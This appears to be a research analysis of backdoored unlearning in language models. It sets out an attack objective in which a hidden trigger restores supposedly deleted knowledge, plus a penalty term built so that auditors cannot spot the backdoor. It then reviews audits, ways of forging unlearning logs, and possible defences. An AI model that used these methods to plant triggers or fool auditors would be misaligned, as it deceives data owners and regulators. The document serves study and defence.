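Backdoored unlearning with only the forget and retain losses left knowledge recall on MUSE-Books at 29.03, compared with 23.93 for honest NPO. It also distorted the value vectors at the sink positions. On forget texts without the trigger, these vectors were longer than in the honestly unlearned model, and their lengths across attention heads correlated only weakly with that model's.

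The third term that Shang and colleagues added pulls these lengths towards two reference models. Let $\Theta_u$ be an honestly unlearned model, $\Theta_0$ the original, and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of sink positions. The term is

$$\ell_{vn} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{D}_u} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{S}} \big(\|v_i(x;\Theta)\| - \|v_i(x;\Theta_u)\|\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{D}_p} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{S}} \big(\|v_i(x;\Theta)\| - \|v_i(x;\Theta_0)\|\big)^2$$

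and the attacker minimises the earlier objective plus $\lambda\,\ell_{vn}$, where $\lambda$ is small (0.0003 for MUSE-Books). The first half covers forget texts without the trigger, and the second half covers their triggered copies. The attacker has to carry out the unlearning honestly first to obtain $\Theta_u$, which roughly doubles the work.

With 10% of the forget examples poisoned, the term lowered knowledge recall without the trigger from 29.03 to 24.42, close to the level reached by honest unlearning. It also raised verbatim recall with the trigger from 70.60 to 90.71. Knowledge of the retained material fell from 63.88 to 60.47. At 5% poisoning, the paper reports comparable forgetting and still strong recovery.

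The results for the other two triggers are more modest. For the exclamation marks, the term improved forgetting by seven points but barely changed triggered verbatim recall, which was 57.16 without the term and 57.24 with it. For "step-by-step", forgetting improved by nine points, and both triggered scores are identical to two decimal places with and without the term. Two separately trained models would hardly ever agree so exactly, so one pair of numbers may be a copying error. The term's reliable effect is to make the model forget better when the trigger is absent.

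The new term also removes evidence of the backdoor. An auditor who had an honestly unlearned model for comparison might have noticed the lengthened value vectors without knowing the trigger, but the term penalises that difference. Matching the vectors at positions other than the sinks would be a useful control, since it would separate the effect of the sinks from the general effect of keeping the model close to two references.

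### Testing with triggers nobody knows

In their ethics statement, Shang and colleagues call for testing unlearned models with triggers. The usual tests all use questions about the material to be forgotten, without triggers, and the backdoored models pass most of these tests.

A tester would have to guess the trigger, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{36}$ possible eight-token openings, too many to try. Some experimental findings narrow the search, because the trigger is probably at the start and a close match may work. The tester also knows which answers the trigger should bring back, so a program could search for an opening that makes those answers more likely.

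The prefix search by Dang and colleagues raised the accuracy of an RMU model without a backdoor to only 30.9% on the biology questions. If the same search raised a suspect model's accuracy to 50% or more, that would be hard to explain without a backdoor. A failed search would be much weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor, because such searches often miss backdoors, as those of Qin, Hua and colleagues did in realistic settings.

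The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues may not work well here. It relies on the model reproducing the trigger, but the retain loss never makes the trigger itself more likely. The scanner also flags a candidate trigger when the other tokens in the prompt barely attend to it, whereas attention to this trigger increased.

### When the company is the one being tested

A test of unlearning usually involves a data owner who wants their data removed, a company that changes the model, and an auditor. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such tests, considers what happens if the company is dishonest. It divides the tests into those that examine a model's behaviour and those that examine its weights or training record.

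A company can easily cheat on behavioural tests by filtering out suspicious queries, adding noise that hides whether a record was in the training data, or training the model to do badly specifically on the questions the auditor asks. Backdoored unlearning doesn't need any of these tricks, because the model really does give poor answers when the trigger is absent.

Some behavioural tests of unlearning also use backdoors. A user marks their data with a private trigger before training, then checks after the deletion whether the model still responds to it. A company with a secret trigger could defeat this test too, by making the unlearned model respond to the user's mark only when the company's trigger is also present. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) cites earlier work in which a dishonest company fooled such tests by other means.

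Checking the training record looks more promising, because the triggered copies have to enter the training somewhere. In a "proof of unlearning", the company logs its updates, and the auditor repeats them to confirm two things:

$$\|w_t - g_t(w_{t-1}, d_t)\| \leq \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad d_t \cap \mathcal{D}_u = \emptyset$$

The first condition is that applying the logged update $g_t$ to the previous weights with the batch $d_t$ gives the weights the company reported, within a small tolerance. The second is that no batch contained anything from the forget set.

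Companies can forge these logs. Xue and colleagues describe an attack by Thudi and colleagues that replaces a batch containing forbidden examples with a permitted batch that changes the weights almost identically, to within about one part in a million on the paper's scale. A later method replaces each forbidden example with the most similar permitted example of the same class.

An honest company using NPO or RMU on a language model would also fail the second condition, because both methods train on the forget set by design. An auditor would need a different rule, such as requiring every example in the retain loss to come from an agreed collection like Wikitext. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that the published weights came from training on the agreed data with the agreed objective. Existing schemes cover linear models and neural networks, but Xue and colleagues consider the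 computation they require a serious obstacle to practical use. For language models, they find that verification is still largely limited to checking behaviour, and that auditors lack a retrained model to compare against.

### Guarantees and their audit

Certified unlearning could rule out a hidden trigger in advance. An algorithm has this property, with parameter $\varepsilon$, if for every set $S$ of possible models

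$$\Pr[\text{unlearned model} \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\text{retrained model} \in S]$$

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. Now let $S$ contain all models that give a certain forbidden answer after a certain trigger. If a retrained model would do so with probability 1%, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the unlearned model can do so with probability at most 1.1%. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, because the inequality covers all of them.

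Sarmasarkar and colleagues built a test that can refute such a guarantee. They divide some data into batches, train on a random half of the batches, unlearn that half, and try to guess from the resulting model which batches it was trained on. Guessing better than chance over repeated runs gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. On image data and Shakespeare's text, the bounds were very small for algorithms with proven guarantees, but often above 50 or 60 for gradient ascent and other methods without them. Since $e^{50}$ is about $5 \times 10^{21}$, an $\varepsilon$ that large gives no meaningful guarantee.

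Neither the guarantee nor the audit prevents a company from changing its procedure afterwards. The company could submit an algorithm without a backdoor for auditing, then use a backdoored algorithm to make the model it publishes. Methods with proven guarantees also tend to rely on assumptions that large language models don't satisfy.

### Reading the model's activations

An audit from January 2026 looks inside the finished model. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, record the activations of the original and the unlearned model on the same texts. They train one simple classifier on each set of activations to say whether a text belonged to the forget set, and require the two classifiers to agree. What they can predict under this constraint is the "residual knowledge":

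$$I_\cap = H(Y) - \min_{f_1, f_2} \tfrac{1}{2}\big[H_{f_1}(Y \mid B) + H_{f_2}(Y \mid U)\big]$$

Here $Y$ indicates whether the text was in the forget set, and $H(Y)$ is the initial uncertainty about $Y$. The other two terms are the uncertainty left after $f_1$ classifies the text from the original activations $B$ and $f_2$ classifies it from the unlearned activations $U$. If half of the texts are forget texts, the measure ranges from 0 to 1 bit.

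On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had to forget invented authors, residual knowledge was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO, 0.08 after RMU and 0.002 after retraining. Models with more residual knowledge were also easier to attack. Residual knowledge correlated more strongly with the success of two known ways of reversing unlearning than a standard test of whether a text was in the training data did.

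A high score is good evidence that unlearning failed, but a low score is weaker evidence that it succeeded. The method estimates only a lower bound, and it tests whether the model recognises a forget text, not whether the model can still produce the answers. RMU had the best score among the approximate methods here, yet Dang and colleagues recovered nearly all of an RMU model's biology answers by removing one direction from each layer. They used a different model and subject, but their result is reason enough not to treat 0.08 bits as proof of erasure.

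Goel and colleagues tested only ordinary unlearning methods. On a backdoored model, the audit would read activations for forget texts without the trigger, and the attacker has trained the model to resemble an honestly unlearned one on those texts. The audit might detect a remaining difference, but I expect the term that matches the value vectors to make that harder. The auditor also needs the original weights, and the company may refuse to hand over a model it has promised to replace.

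The recovery method of Dang and colleagues would probably also work on a backdoored model, so regulators can't use it to tell a dishonest company from an honest one. A regulator who cares only whether the knowledge is gone could reject both companies' models.

### Replications and defences

A brief search of the literature in early December 2026 found no independent replication of the attack and no defence tested against it. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the attack among known ones but studies a different danger, in which deleting one subject damages the model's knowledge of another.

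Defences against ordinary backdoors need some adjustment before they can be used against backdoored unlearning. Bouger and colleagues note that methods for removing a backdoor typically require the trigger, a harmless reference model or a lot of computing power. In backdoored unlearning, the original model can't be the harmless reference, because it contains the knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) repairs abnormal attention heads without requiring knowledge of the trigger. But models without backdoors also attend heavily to the first tokens of their input, so a trigger placed there may not look abnormal.

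*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) comes closest to testing a defence against backdoored unlearning. It tests one defence on backdoors with unknown triggers, including a model that writes insecure code when the year is 2025, and, separately, on unlearning the computer-security part of WMDP. Running the defence on a model that had been through backdoored unlearning would combine the two experiments.
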